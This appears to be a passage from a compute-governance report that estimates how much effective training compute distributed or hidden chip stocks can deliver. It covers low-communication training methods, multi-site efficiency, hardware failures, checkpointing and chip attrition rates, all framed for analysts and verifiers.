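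Google also tested the method over real distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization over the same network, but a developer would normally reserve extra bandwidth for conventional synchronization, and Google had not.

Gossip methods do without an exchange that includes every site. In *NoLoCo* (2025), each site shares updates with only some of the others, and information spreads gradually through the network. No site has to wait for the slowest one, but the copies of the model never match exactly. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) divides each exchange into a part that runs during training and a part that the sites must wait for. Operators can shorten the second part to keep the chips busier or extend it to keep the copies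 more alike. In tests with models of up to about a billion parameters, it kept chips considerably busier than DiLoCo on slow links, with similar training progress.

Gossip does little to reduce the data sent, because a plain exchange between two sites sends one copy of the update in each direction and a ring all-reduce sends at most two copies per site. Gossip mainly reduces waiting, which matters most with dozens of unreliable sites, so a state with a few large sites would gain little from it.

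### The memory condition

DiLoCo and its variants normally require every site to hold the whole model. The AdamW optimizer stores two running averages alongside each parameter, so training needs three numbers per parameter, usually of four bytes each. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs 1.2 TB, the combined memory of 15 H100s, before counting gradients and activations. This is close to Rahman's result for 16 H100s.

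DiLoCo also stores the last shared copy of the model and the outer momentum, which brings the total to 2 TB. Douillard and colleagues point out that Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of this extra data in the servers' ordinary memory and load only the fragment it is exchanging. The chips then need only about 2% more memory than in ordinary training.

The memory condition is easy to meet at a site with thousands of chips but much harder at a very small one, particularly with mixture-of-experts models. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need about 8 TB of memory at every site, the capacity of about 100 H100s. This supports Rahman's proposal for a memory limit.

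If the model does not fit at one site, the operators can divide it between sites, usually with pipeline parallelism. Every token then has to pass through all the sites, so they cannot work independently for H steps. Suppose a 100-billion-parameter model passes 10,000 numbers per token from one layer to the next, and two sites each hold half of the layers. With 16 million tokens per 10-second step and 16 bits per number, 320 GB must cross the link in each direction during each step. This requires 256 Gbps each way, more than exchanging full gradients at every step.

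Epoch AI gives two reasons this may still be workable. First, as a model gets wider, the arithmetic per token grows with the square of the width, while the traffic grows only in proportion to the width, so communication takes up a smaller share of the time in larger models. Second, Pluralis Research has compressed the data sent between layers by up to 100 times and trained an 8-billion-parameter model with this method. The same compression would reduce the 256 Gbps to about 2.6 Gbps if it worked equally well for a model more than ten times as large.

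Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute because most of the work is generating text. A site that only generates text does not need the optimizer's data, so a 100-billion-parameter model takes up 200 GB at 16 bits per parameter and fits on three H100s or H20s. The site receives new weights from time to time and sends back text, which is tiny compared with the weights. It can use weights that are two to five updates old, so it does not have to stop while new ones arrive. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, Prime Intellect combined the output of more than 800 machines, and the machines generating text used four times as much compute as those doing the training. Slow links between sites therefore constrain post-training less than they constrain pretraining.

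## How much compute is lost when training is split across sites

Splitting a training run across sites can waste compute in two ways. Chips may have to wait for data from other sites, which lowers utilization and is counted in u. Their work may also improve the model less than the same arithmetic would in a single cluster, which is counted in e, the multi-site efficiency. With two sites e is close to 1, but with hundreds it may be 0.25 or less.

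### Busy chips that learn less

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulates how long chips wait on the network when a 405-billion-parameter model is trained with DiLoCo. If the sites exchange updates every 100 steps, a 2 Gbps link keeps the chips computing 50% of the time, and a 34 Gbps link keeps them computing 95% of the time. If they exchange updates every 300 steps, 0.7 Gbps and 13 Gbps are enough to reach the same percentages.

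Splitting training also wastes compute in a second way, which a chip monitor does not show because the chips stay busy. In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained a 512-million-parameter model in up to 64 copies, always on the same number of tokens. Ordinary training reached a loss (prediction error) of 2.633, while standard DiLoCo with 64 copies reached 2.863. Ordinary training of a 178-million-parameter model reached nearly the same loss, 2.881, with about an eighth of the compute, so some 85% of the compute used by the 64 copies was wasted. A better way of combining the updates lowered the loss to 2.716, which still corresponds to wasting about half of the compute.

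In ordinary training, every step uses the whole batch. With 64 copies of the model, each copy takes its steps on a sixty-fourth of the batch, so the steps are noisier and the copies move in somewhat different directions. Averaging keeps the changes the copies have in common and cancels much of the rest, so the compute that produced the canceled changes is wasted. *High dimensional theory of two-phase optimizers* (2026) shows mathematically, in a simplified setting, that more copies produce more noise if the total batch stays the same.

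Methods that reduce waiting can make this loss worse. In Eager DiLoCo, each copy continues with its own update instead of waiting for the average. *LACCO* (2026) found that this hardly mattered with two copies of a 134-million-parameter model, but with 16 copies the model's prediction error (its loss) was 3.445, compared with 3.143 for standard DiLoCo. The paper's own method also trains during exchanges, but its loss stayed within 1% of DiLoCo's. In a 16-worker experiment in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, larger batches kept the chips busier but made the model's predictions somewhat worse.

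### Experiments with up to eight copies

Charles and colleagues compared ordinary training with DiLoCo, using one, two, four or eight copies of the model that exchanged updates every 30 steps. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and tuned the learning rates and batch size for each case. They then trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters in up to four copies, using settings predicted from the smaller models. The table shows how much higher or lower DiLoCo's loss was than that of ordinary training on the same number of tokens.

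| Parameters | Loss in ordinary training | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | 2.784 | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

These differences look small, but loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In the ordinary runs, it was roughly proportional to parameters^−0.0953. Tokens grew in step with parameters, so compute grew with the square of the parameters, and loss was proportional to compute^−0.0477. The extra compute needed to undo a 1% increase in loss is therefore about 23%:

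1.01^(1/0.0477) ≈ 1.23

This conversion gives an e of 0.95 with four copies and 0.80 with eight for the model with 2.4 billion parameters. For the smallest model, e is only 0.45 with eight copies. The conversion probably understates the compute lost for very large models, because it assumes that loss can fall to zero, whereas some prediction error always remains.

With two copies, the larger models did slightly better than in ordinary training, which would put e just above 1. But DiLoCo's extra optimizer also helped when there was only one copy, so the gain doesn't come from splitting the run. Since a single cluster could use the same optimizer, an analyst should treat 1 as the maximum value of e.

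The comparison uses the best batch size for each method. Larger batches harmed ordinary training much more than they harmed DiLoCo, so a project that needs very large batches to finish on time may lose less compute by using DiLoCo than the table shows.

The penalty shrank as models grew, up to 2.4 billion parameters. The trend lines that Charles and colleagues fitted imply that training with four copies should match ordinary training at around 4 billion parameters and beat it in larger models. But in runs with 4 and 10 billion parameters, the loss was still 0.3% higher than with ordinary training. The untuned settings may explain this, but the result is a reason not to assume that the penalty disappears in the largest models.

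*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* is more encouraging, since eight copies matched ordinary training on benchmarks for models with up to 9 billion parameters. But an e of 0.8 or 0.9 could easily go unnoticed because benchmarks are a coarse measure. Some of the paper's scores for ordinary training differed by one to four points between runs that should have been about equally good.

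### The largest runs so far

The largest low-communication training run with well-documented compute produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72.7 billion parameters. At least 70 participants trained it over the public internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). The run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. An average of 16.9 copies of the model, and at most 20, contributed to each exchange.

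In the Covenant run, the copies of the model trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues give a figure of 82% for INTELLECT-1. Covenant's advantage came from stronger compression. Participants sent one value in 64, rounded to 2 bits, and used error feedback. Including overhead, this reduced traffic by a factor of 146.

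It is harder to tell how much the updates improved the model. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had trained on almost twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Covenant-72B scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for Llama 2. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the two models were trained on different data. Better data could have hidden a substantial loss from splitting, so the comparison can't be used to estimate e.

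Some other runs had more parameters but not necessarily more compute. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls Orion-100B the largest decentralized run ever announced. Orion used 48 A100s in five data centers and reached about 65% of the speed of centralized training. Those chips would need about a year at peak speed to do as much arithmetic as Covenant's run, so Orion almost certainly used less compute. It may not have the most parameters either, because *DiLoCoX* (2025) had already reported pretraining a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1 Gbps network. The network that produced Covenant-72B plans a trillion-parameter run, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026).

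The best example with hundreds of machines is Pluralis-8B. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues report in *Agora* (2026) that 330 computers, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained this 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Per unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as an H100 cluster would have, and the loss stayed close to that of a centralized run. However, each machine held only one of the model's seven parts, so there were never more than about 47 complete copies, and the run used only 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

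### Rahman's efficiency model

Rahman combines results like these into a model of the losses. It multiplies the arithmetic done at all sites by an efficiency η, which has up to four factors:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

| Factor | Source of the loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| η_H | Copies drift apart between exchanges | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| η_comp | Compression makes updates less accurate | 0.99 |
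| η_rep | The average combines many different copies | 0.15 to 0.90 |
| η_act | Sites that each hold part of the model compress the data passing between them | 0.56 with eight parts, on cautious assumptions |

The first factor is 1 − α × log10(H), where H is the number of steps between exchanges and α is smaller for larger models. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so 50 steps between exchanges give a factor of 0.915. The compression factor of 0.99 is based on Covenant-72B, but it is partly a judgment because nobody trained that model without compression for comparison. The last factor is 1 if every site holds a full copy of the model.

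The number of copies affects η most. If the sites exchange updates every 50 steps and hold full copies, the first two factors together lose about 9% of the compute. The third factor then puts η between 0.14 and 0.82. In Rahman's simulations with about 19 steps between exchanges, η is 0.80 with two copies, 0.60 with seven and 0.37 with 34. The value for two copies is pessimistic, because Charles and colleagues found no loss in their larger models.

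A separate penalty, χ, applies when the model is too small for its compute budget, which can happen when each site has too little memory for a larger one. Developers can still use the whole budget by training on more text, but a small model gains less and less from it. In Rahman's results, χ is 0.63 for a model trained on seven times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, and 0.21 at 51 times. Developers often choose to overtrain somewhat because small models are cheaper to run, so χ overstates the loss when the overtraining is moderate. If the penalty applies, e is η × χ.

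Rahman concludes that a well-resourced developer with up to two years could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using only sites too small for any proposal to require their registration. Rahman's comparison uses the compute that remains after multiplying by η. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits the operations actually performed, so a violation would occur sooner. For example, sites that perform 2 × 10^24 FLOP at an e of 0.4 produce a model worth 8 × 10^23 FLOP in a single cluster, but they have done twice as much training as the draft allows. An analyst would therefore set e to 1 to check whether a project crossed such a limit, and use the lower value to judge how capable the model could be.

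### Extrapolating beyond 16 copies

Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters. The paper's scenarios have up to 250 times as many copies and 10 to 300 times as many parameters. Rahman acknowledges the precise values become very uncertain at the largest scales.

Epoch AI uses a simpler extrapolation. It reads the results of Charles and colleagues as a 1.5-fold loss of compute with eight copies, and estimates that 10,000 copies would need six times the compute of a single cluster. Both figures fit the formula

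e = copies^−0.195

which assumes that every doubling of the number of copies costs the same share of compute, about 13%.

Experiments by Horoi and colleagues allow a partial test. The table shows their results for the 512-million-parameter model with standard DiLoCo and with IsoLoCo, their improved method. The values of e are rough because they come from comparing each loss with the losses from ordinary training at 178 and 512 million parameters.

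| Copies | Loss, DiLoCo | e, DiLoCo | Loss, IsoLoCo | e, IsoLoCo | e, Epoch AI's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.639 | 0.95 | 2.593 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 2.675 | 0.69 | 2.610 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 2.706 | 0.53 | 2.628 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 32 | 2.767 | 0.31 | 2.676 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 64 | 2.863 | 0.14 | 2.716 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The formula describes standard DiLoCo quite well up to 16 copies. Beyond that, each doubling loses more compute than the one before, and at 64 copies the formula gives three times the measured value. Extrapolating from eight copies to several hundred can therefore be far too optimistic. The better method happens to bring the result at 64 copies back to about what the formula gives.

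The test may also overstate the penalty. With 64 copies, each copy processed about 30,000 tokens per step, compared with about 390,000 for each copy of Covenant-72B. Larger models can use larger batches, which give each copy more data and reduce noise. The penalty for 64 copies fell with model size here too, from 10.9% of the loss at 178 million parameters to 8.7% at 512 million. No published experiment measures the penalty for a model with 100 billion parameters in hundreds of copies, and it could be well above or below these values.

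### Volunteers and states

In 2025, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that training a frontier model across ordinary computers on the internet was almost impossible because the connections were too slow and unreliable. He thought several smaller data centers might manage it. Epoch AI was more optimistic in a review published that December. It concluded that bandwidth would probably not prevent decentralized training at frontier scale, but thought decentralized projects were unlikely to gather enough compute for it before 2030.

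That forecast is about how many people will contribute chips. According to Epoch AI, the largest decentralized runs used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models, but their compute had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, against five-fold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI looked at other networks to see whether the growth could last. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak, enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. AI hardware worth as much as the Bitcoin network's equipment, about $30 billion, could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

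Rahman and Epoch AI therefore agree on the technical question. Rahman asks whether a developer that already has the money and the chips could cross a legal threshold, which may be far below the frontier. That question is more relevant to a state with a hidden stock of chips.

A state with a few large sites also avoids several of the losses that volunteers face:

- It needs fewer copies. All the chips at one site can train a single copy over fast local links, so 50,000 chips at five sites need only five copies.
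- Each site has enough memory for a model of the right size, so χ should be close to 1.
- It can trust its own sites. Covenant's organizers had to check contributions from strangers. On average 24.4 participants were active in a round, but only 16.9 contributed to the update, so about 30% of the submissions went unused.

Secrecy weakens these advantages. Compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told the publication Transformer that each data center in a frontier project would still be too big to hide. A state that used many small sites instead would be closer to the volunteers' situation and would lose efficiency.

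### Values of e

The values below are for low-communication pretraining with a full copy of a suitably sized model at each site. Nearby sites count as one site, with e = 1 between them, if their links are fast enough to exchange gradients at every step. The last column applies the central value to the mixed stock of 51,000 H100e, assuming 100 days at 30% utilization and 5% of the time lost to waiting. At a single site, the same stock would deliver 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

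| Sites | Low | Central | High | Single-cluster equivalent of the mixed stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Several hundred | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

For two sites, the measurements on models with 4 and 10 billion parameters suggest a value of 1, while Rahman's model gives 0.80. For ten sites, the central value is slightly below the 0.80 measured with eight copies of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. The high value allows for better ways of combining updates and a smaller penalty in larger models.

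The values for several hundred sites are largely guesswork. Epoch AI's formula gives 0.33 for 300 copies, but standard DiLoCo had already fallen to 0.14 with 64 copies of a small model. The high value is right only if the improved methods still work, and larger models still help, far beyond the tested range. If the sites are too small for a suitable model, the analyst should also multiply by χ, which could take e below 0.1.

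Time spent waiting is a separate deduction from u. When each site holds a full copy of the model, 5% is a reasonable central estimate of this loss and 20% a pessimistic one, based on Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-1. When each machine held only part of the model, as in Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B, training speed fell by about 35%.

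## Failures, downtime and ageing hardware

In ordinary training, one faulty chip can stop thousands of others. The lost time lowers a, the availability factor in the formula, and grows with the size of the cluster. Some chips also fail permanently, which reduces N over the months and years, so longer projects lose more chips.

### Interruptions, faults and dead chips

An interruption is any event that stops a run, and the hardware often survives it. Nvidia's chips report faults as numbered codes, and Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) sorts the codes recorded on a cluster of 504 B200s by remedy. A memory page fault requires only a restart of the program, an NVLink connection error requires a reset of the chip, and a chip that has lost contact with its server requires a reboot.

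A repairable fault can still put a server out of use for a long time. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer in Illinois with 1,168 Nvidia chips. In one case, a chip's control processor stopped responding and the server was out of service for 23 hours, although it needed only a reboot.

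Silent errors are wrong results that a chip produces without reporting a fault. When the chips combine their gradients, one wrong value can spoil every copy of the model. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), Salpekar, Varma and colleagues counted 37 interruptions from silent or numerical errors during a run with about 32,000 GPUs at Meta, and traced all of them to seven servers. Finding the causes took several hours to several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

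Other faults slow a chip down without stopping it, and the rest of the cluster has to wait for it. Lablup cites a study in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 chips had slow components and finished 35% later on average. In another study it cites, slow components wasted 10% of all chip-hours, mostly because of unevenly divided work rather than broken hardware. These slowdowns lower u, not a. A utilization figure averaged over a whole run already includes them, so deducting them again would count them twice.

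### How often large runs stop

The usual reference is Meta's record for Llama 3.1 405B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or one every three hours. Dividing the chip-hours by the interruptions gives

16,384 × 54 × 24 / 419 ≈ 51,000 chip-hours per interruption

Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions, or 35% (the paper prints 30.1%, which does not match its own count). Faults in the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 72, software bugs 54, network switches and cables 35, and unplanned server maintenance 32. Meta also stopped the run 47 times on purpose, mostly for maintenance and updates. The cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and only three incidents required significant manual work.

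The table compares this record with other clusters. The rates are calculated from the published counts, assuming eight GPUs per server for Meta's 32,000-GPU run.

| Run or cluster | Chips | Record | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's OPT-175B | 992 A100 | More than 40 in two weeks | under 8,300 |
| Meta research clusters | 1,024 A100 per job | One every 7.9 hours | 8,100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 H100 | 419 in 54 days | 51,000 |
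| Lablup's cluster | 504 B200 | 17 in 55 days | 39,000 |
| Newer Meta run | about 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 83,000 |
| Meta's estimate for a larger cluster | 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 30,000 |

The OPT figure comes from a survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), and the figure for Meta's research clusters comes from *TrainMover* (2024). The sources do not all count the same events. For example, Lablup's count of 17 failures excludes many network and software problems, while the OPT count includes every kind of interruption.

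Meta's newer run was more reliable than the Llama run, partly because engineers had fixed specific GPU faults and quickly removed malfunctioning chips. Faulty GPU computation caused only 7% of the newer run's interruptions, and memory became the largest cause at 23%. But the estimate for 100,000 GPUs implies almost three times as many failures per chip as on the 32,000-GPU run. Extrapolating from a smaller cluster's failure rate may therefore underestimate failures on a larger one.

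Engineers also stop runs to change the code or the data. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes a job on 1,000 GPUs that started 28 times in ten days, or about once every 9,000 chip-hours. Deliberate restarts made up 17% of incidents on ByteDance's platform over three months. A secret project with little-tested software would probably need many such restarts.

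If chips fail independently, the average time between interruptions is inversely proportional to the number of chips. At one interruption per 50,000 chip-hours, a run on 1,000 chips stops about every two days and a run on 50,000 chips about once an hour. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between chips, cites an estimate that even if each network link lasts five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour.

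### Saving progress and restarting

The training program regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters and the optimizer's data. After a crash, it loads the last checkpoint instead of starting again from the beginning, and repeats the work done since then. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts the time spent saving checkpoints, repeating work and restarting as unproductive.

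Saving more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat after an interruption. Suppose training pauses for a time s at each save, the program saves once every τ, and interruptions come every M on average.

- Saving takes up a share s/τ of the time.
- An interruption comes on average halfway between two saves, so it destroys τ/2 of work. The share lost is τ/(2M).
- The total, s/τ + τ/(2M), is smallest when the two parts are equal. This gives the best interval and the resulting loss:

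τ = √(2 × s × M)

loss ≈ √(2 × s / M)

At the table's assumed rate of one interruption per 50,000 chip-hours, M is about 60 minutes for 50,000 chips. If each save takes one minute, the program should save every 11 minutes, and the run loses about 18% of its time. With five-second saves, the best interval is just over three minutes and the loss is about 5%. Restarts add a loss equal to the restart time divided by M.

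| Chips | Time between interruptions | Loss with one-minute saves | Loss with five-second saves | Further loss with ten-minute restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 8% | 2.4% | 3% |
| 50,000 | 1 hour | 18% | 5% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 26% | 7% | 33% |

The loss from saving and repeated work grows with the square root of the number of chips, but the loss from restarts grows in direct proportion to that number. Fast restarts therefore matter more than fast saves in a very large cluster.

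The time a save takes depends mostly on the size of the model and the speed of the storage. The storage in Lablup's cluster could write 250 GB/s in theory but averaged 40 GB/s, or 16% of that, during saves. At that speed, saving the 1.2 TB of a 100-billion-parameter model would take 30 seconds. The pause can be much shorter if the chips resume training while the data is still being sent to storage. ByteDance's system saves a checkpoint at every training step and keeps backup copies on other servers in the cluster, which slows training by less than 0.9%, according to Wan and colleagues. After a failure, almost no work has to be repeated, and nearly all the remaining loss comes from finding the fault and restarting.

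Finding a fault can take much longer than loading a checkpoint. At ByteDance, failures with a clear error message took about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to locate. But if a job hangs, the standard software may report nothing for 30 or 60 minutes. One such hang took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose, and one silent error took more than eight hours of tests.

The chips must then set up their connections again. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which this took 1,000 seconds on 2,048 GPUs. With Meta's customized software, it took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, but a complete restart on 98,000 GPUs still took up to 10 minutes.

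Less practised operators take longer to recover from failures. In Lablup's cluster, the median downtime was 1.9 hours when software retried automatically and 3.3 hours when people restarted the job. The cluster had 17 failures in 55 days, so even at 3.3 hours each, downtime would take up only about 4% of the time. But a run on 50,000 chips with an interruption every hour would make almost no progress if each recovery took that long.

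### Spares and fault-tolerant training

Spare servers shorten restarts because operators don't have to wait for a repair. In Meta's tests, finding replacement GPUs took up to five minutes if the job had to request them from the company's cloud, and much less if spares were standing by. Lablup's cluster had three spares among its 63 servers, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 60 servers with four more as spares. Cui and colleagues found in simulations that large jobs would need 5% to 20% extra capacity if servers were as reliable as Delta's, which were each available 99.5% of the time. The 5% of spares in the earlier example of 100,000 acquired chips is therefore at the low end of that range.

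Operators also have to keep faulty servers out of training runs. If 0.1% of servers are faulty, a run on 1,000 servers picked at random has a 63% chance of including at least one faulty server. Meta checks every server in its research clusters every five minutes and stops using any that fail an important check. A few machines tend to cause most of the problems. In Lablup's 63-server cluster, three servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job.

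Fault-tolerant training lets most of the cluster continue after a failure. Salpekar and colleagues divide the chips into 10 to 20 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts. While the other groups carry out a training step, the restarted group copies the current parameters from a healthy one and contributes a gradient of zero. It then resumes normal training. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this reduced the stall after each failure from 10 minutes to 3. With a failure every 18 minutes, the share of time spent on useful training would rise from 44% to 80%. Experiments with 256 GPUs showed no significant effect on model quality.

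Training across several sites can have the same advantage if the training method does not make them wait for each other. If 50,000 chips are split equally among five sites, each site stops about every five hours, whereas a single cluster would stop every hour. With one-minute saves and ten-minute restarts, the loss falls from about 35% to 12%. This could make up for much of the compute that splitting wastes, although a single cluster could also use fault-tolerant training.

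### Values of a

The values below are for a single site.

| Chips | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 to 30,000 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| About 100,000 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

For the smaller clusters, the low value is close to the 77% reached in Reflection's Beam run, and the central value is close to the Llama record. ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, and Meta's newer run reached 95% to 97%. For 100,000 chips, the low value is Meta's estimate without fault-tolerant training, and the central value is its estimate with it. The high value combines the three-minute stalls of Meta's method with the failure rate of its 32,000-GPU run.

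An inexperienced team could do worse than the low value even with few chips. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports, citing a review, that Meta spent 56% of OPT-175B's training time dealing with failures, on fewer than 1,000 GPUs. Huawei's chips may also fail more often than Nvidia's. IFP describes the software for Huawei's chips as prone to malfunction and hard to fix, especially in large clusters, but gives no usable failure rate.

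The number of interruptions depends on the number of chips, not their speed. The mixed stock used in earlier examples is equivalent to 51,000 H100s but contains 90,000 chips, so a training run using all of them at a single site would stop about every 33 minutes. If a is 0.80, the stock's output over 100 days at 30% utilization falls from 1.3 × 10^26 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

### How fast chips die

The attrition rate λ is the yearly rate at which chips are permanently lost. A figure of 9% is common and comes from the Llama record. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, arrives at it by adding the 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs to the 72 from GPU memory and scaling the result up to a year:

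(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9%

This calculation counts faults rather than dead chips, and Meta did not report how many GPUs it had to replace. A reset or reboot clears many such faults, and one bad chip can cause several interruptions before operators remove it. The rate of permanent loss in that cluster was therefore probably well below 9%, at least during those 54 days. The record does not cover chips that are several years old.

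The same article reports a much more pessimistic claim, that data center GPUs last one to three years under heavy use. The source is an anonymous AI architect at Google whose identity Shilov could not verify. The claim still circulates, for example in BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces it to a screenshot that probably came from a paid interview service for investors, and argues that such interviews reward confident answers.

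Goedecke also collects evidence that chips can last longer. Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, a chip introduced in 2020. Google has reported running eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization. Both companies were describing their own equipment, and neither gave the share of chips that had failed.

The best long-term data come from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that had 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs and ran for almost seven years. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues) reports that failures were rare at first but increased sharply from mid-2015. At the peak, Titan lost 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU, an annual rate of 23%. The cause was a manufacturing defect on the card that carried the GPU, not in the GPU chip. By July 2017, the laboratory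 had replaced 9,500 GPUs.

For a simplified comparison, Zimmer and colleagues then assumed one failure a day among the 9,500 new GPUs and five a day among the 9,188 old ones, or 3.8% and 20% a year. These rates include failures that a repair could fix, so they are better as upper limits on permanent loss than as estimates of it.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a loss rate of 30% a year, based on a study in which Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years before failing. That lifespan reflects the defective cards. Goedecke reads the published data as showing that more than 95% of the GPUs in the coolest part of Titan's cabinets survived three years, which implies a loss of less than 2% a year.

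Investors separately disagree about how quickly AI chips lose their value. According to the National Law Review, Michael Burry, an investor who has bet against Nvidia, argues that the chips have an economic life of two to three years, while companies spread their cost over four to six. In 2025 Amazon cut the estimated life of some servers from six years to five (Advisor Perspectives, 2025), while Meta lengthened its estimate. The cloud company CoreWeave says that A100s and H100s still fetch about 95% of their original value (Duprey, 2026, *Was Michael Burry Right About AI Stocks for the Wrong Reason?*).

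A chip's economic life depends on whether a newer chip would do the same work more cheaply. This matters little to a state that cannot easily buy newer chips, which would keep an old chip for as long as it worked. Even commercial developers use chips for longer than the pessimists suggest. IFP found that recent generations stayed in use to train frontier models for about four years.

### Heat, parts and repairs

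A hidden stock may lose chips faster than a commercial cluster because it lacks the manufacturer's help. According to *ReviveMoE*, IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures required repair by the vendor. These rates add up to roughly 24% to 60% a year. If a secret project could repair only four fifths of such failures, it would lose about 5% to 12% of its hardware a year.

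Help from vendors also reduces downtime. Engineers from five organizations, including Nvidia and the storage supplier, jointly monitored the cluster that Lablup describes. They diagnosed a storage problem that appeared with 60 servers but not in tests with two to four. A secret project would have to solve most such problems without outside help.

Replacement parts can run out even for a customer with the manufacturer's full support. When Titan's GPUs began to fail, Nvidia no longer made them. Until more replacements became available, the laboratory had to choose which GPUs to replace first, using Nvidia's predictions of which would fail next. Operators without a supplier can take parts from broken servers to repair others. H100s usually come eight to a server, so if every failed chip put its whole server out of use, losing 3% of chips in a year would disable more than 20% of the servers.

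Poor cooling shortens the life of chips and makes them less reliable. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020), which analyzes more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation, found that heat was the main contributor to failures and that reliability depended strongly on cooling. GPUs near the top of a rack failed sooner and more often than those lower down. During the Llama run, midday heat changed training speed by only 1% to 2%, but that was in a purpose-built data center. An improvised site could lose more speed and more chips.

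For a well-cooled stock with access to parts, 3% a year is a reasonable value of λ. For a stock without vendor support, 9% is a cautious central value, though not because of the Llama record. A rate of 20% would fit bad cooling or a defect like Titan's. A verifier who wants an upper bound on training compute should use 3% or less.

### Usable chip-time without replacements

If chips die at a constant rate and nobody replaces them, N × e^(−λt) of the original N chips still work after t years. Adding up the working chips over a project of T years gives the usable chip-time:

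usable chip-time = N × (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

With T in years, the result is in chip-years and replaces N × T in the formula for C. The table shows the average chip-years each original chip delivers, with the share of the loss-free total in brackets.

| Attrition rate (λ) | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.99 (99%) | 2.87 (96%) | 4.64 (93%) |
| 9% | 0.96 (96%) | 2.63 (88%) | 4.03 (81%) |
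| 20% | 0.91 (91%) | 2.26 (75%) | 3.16 (63%) |

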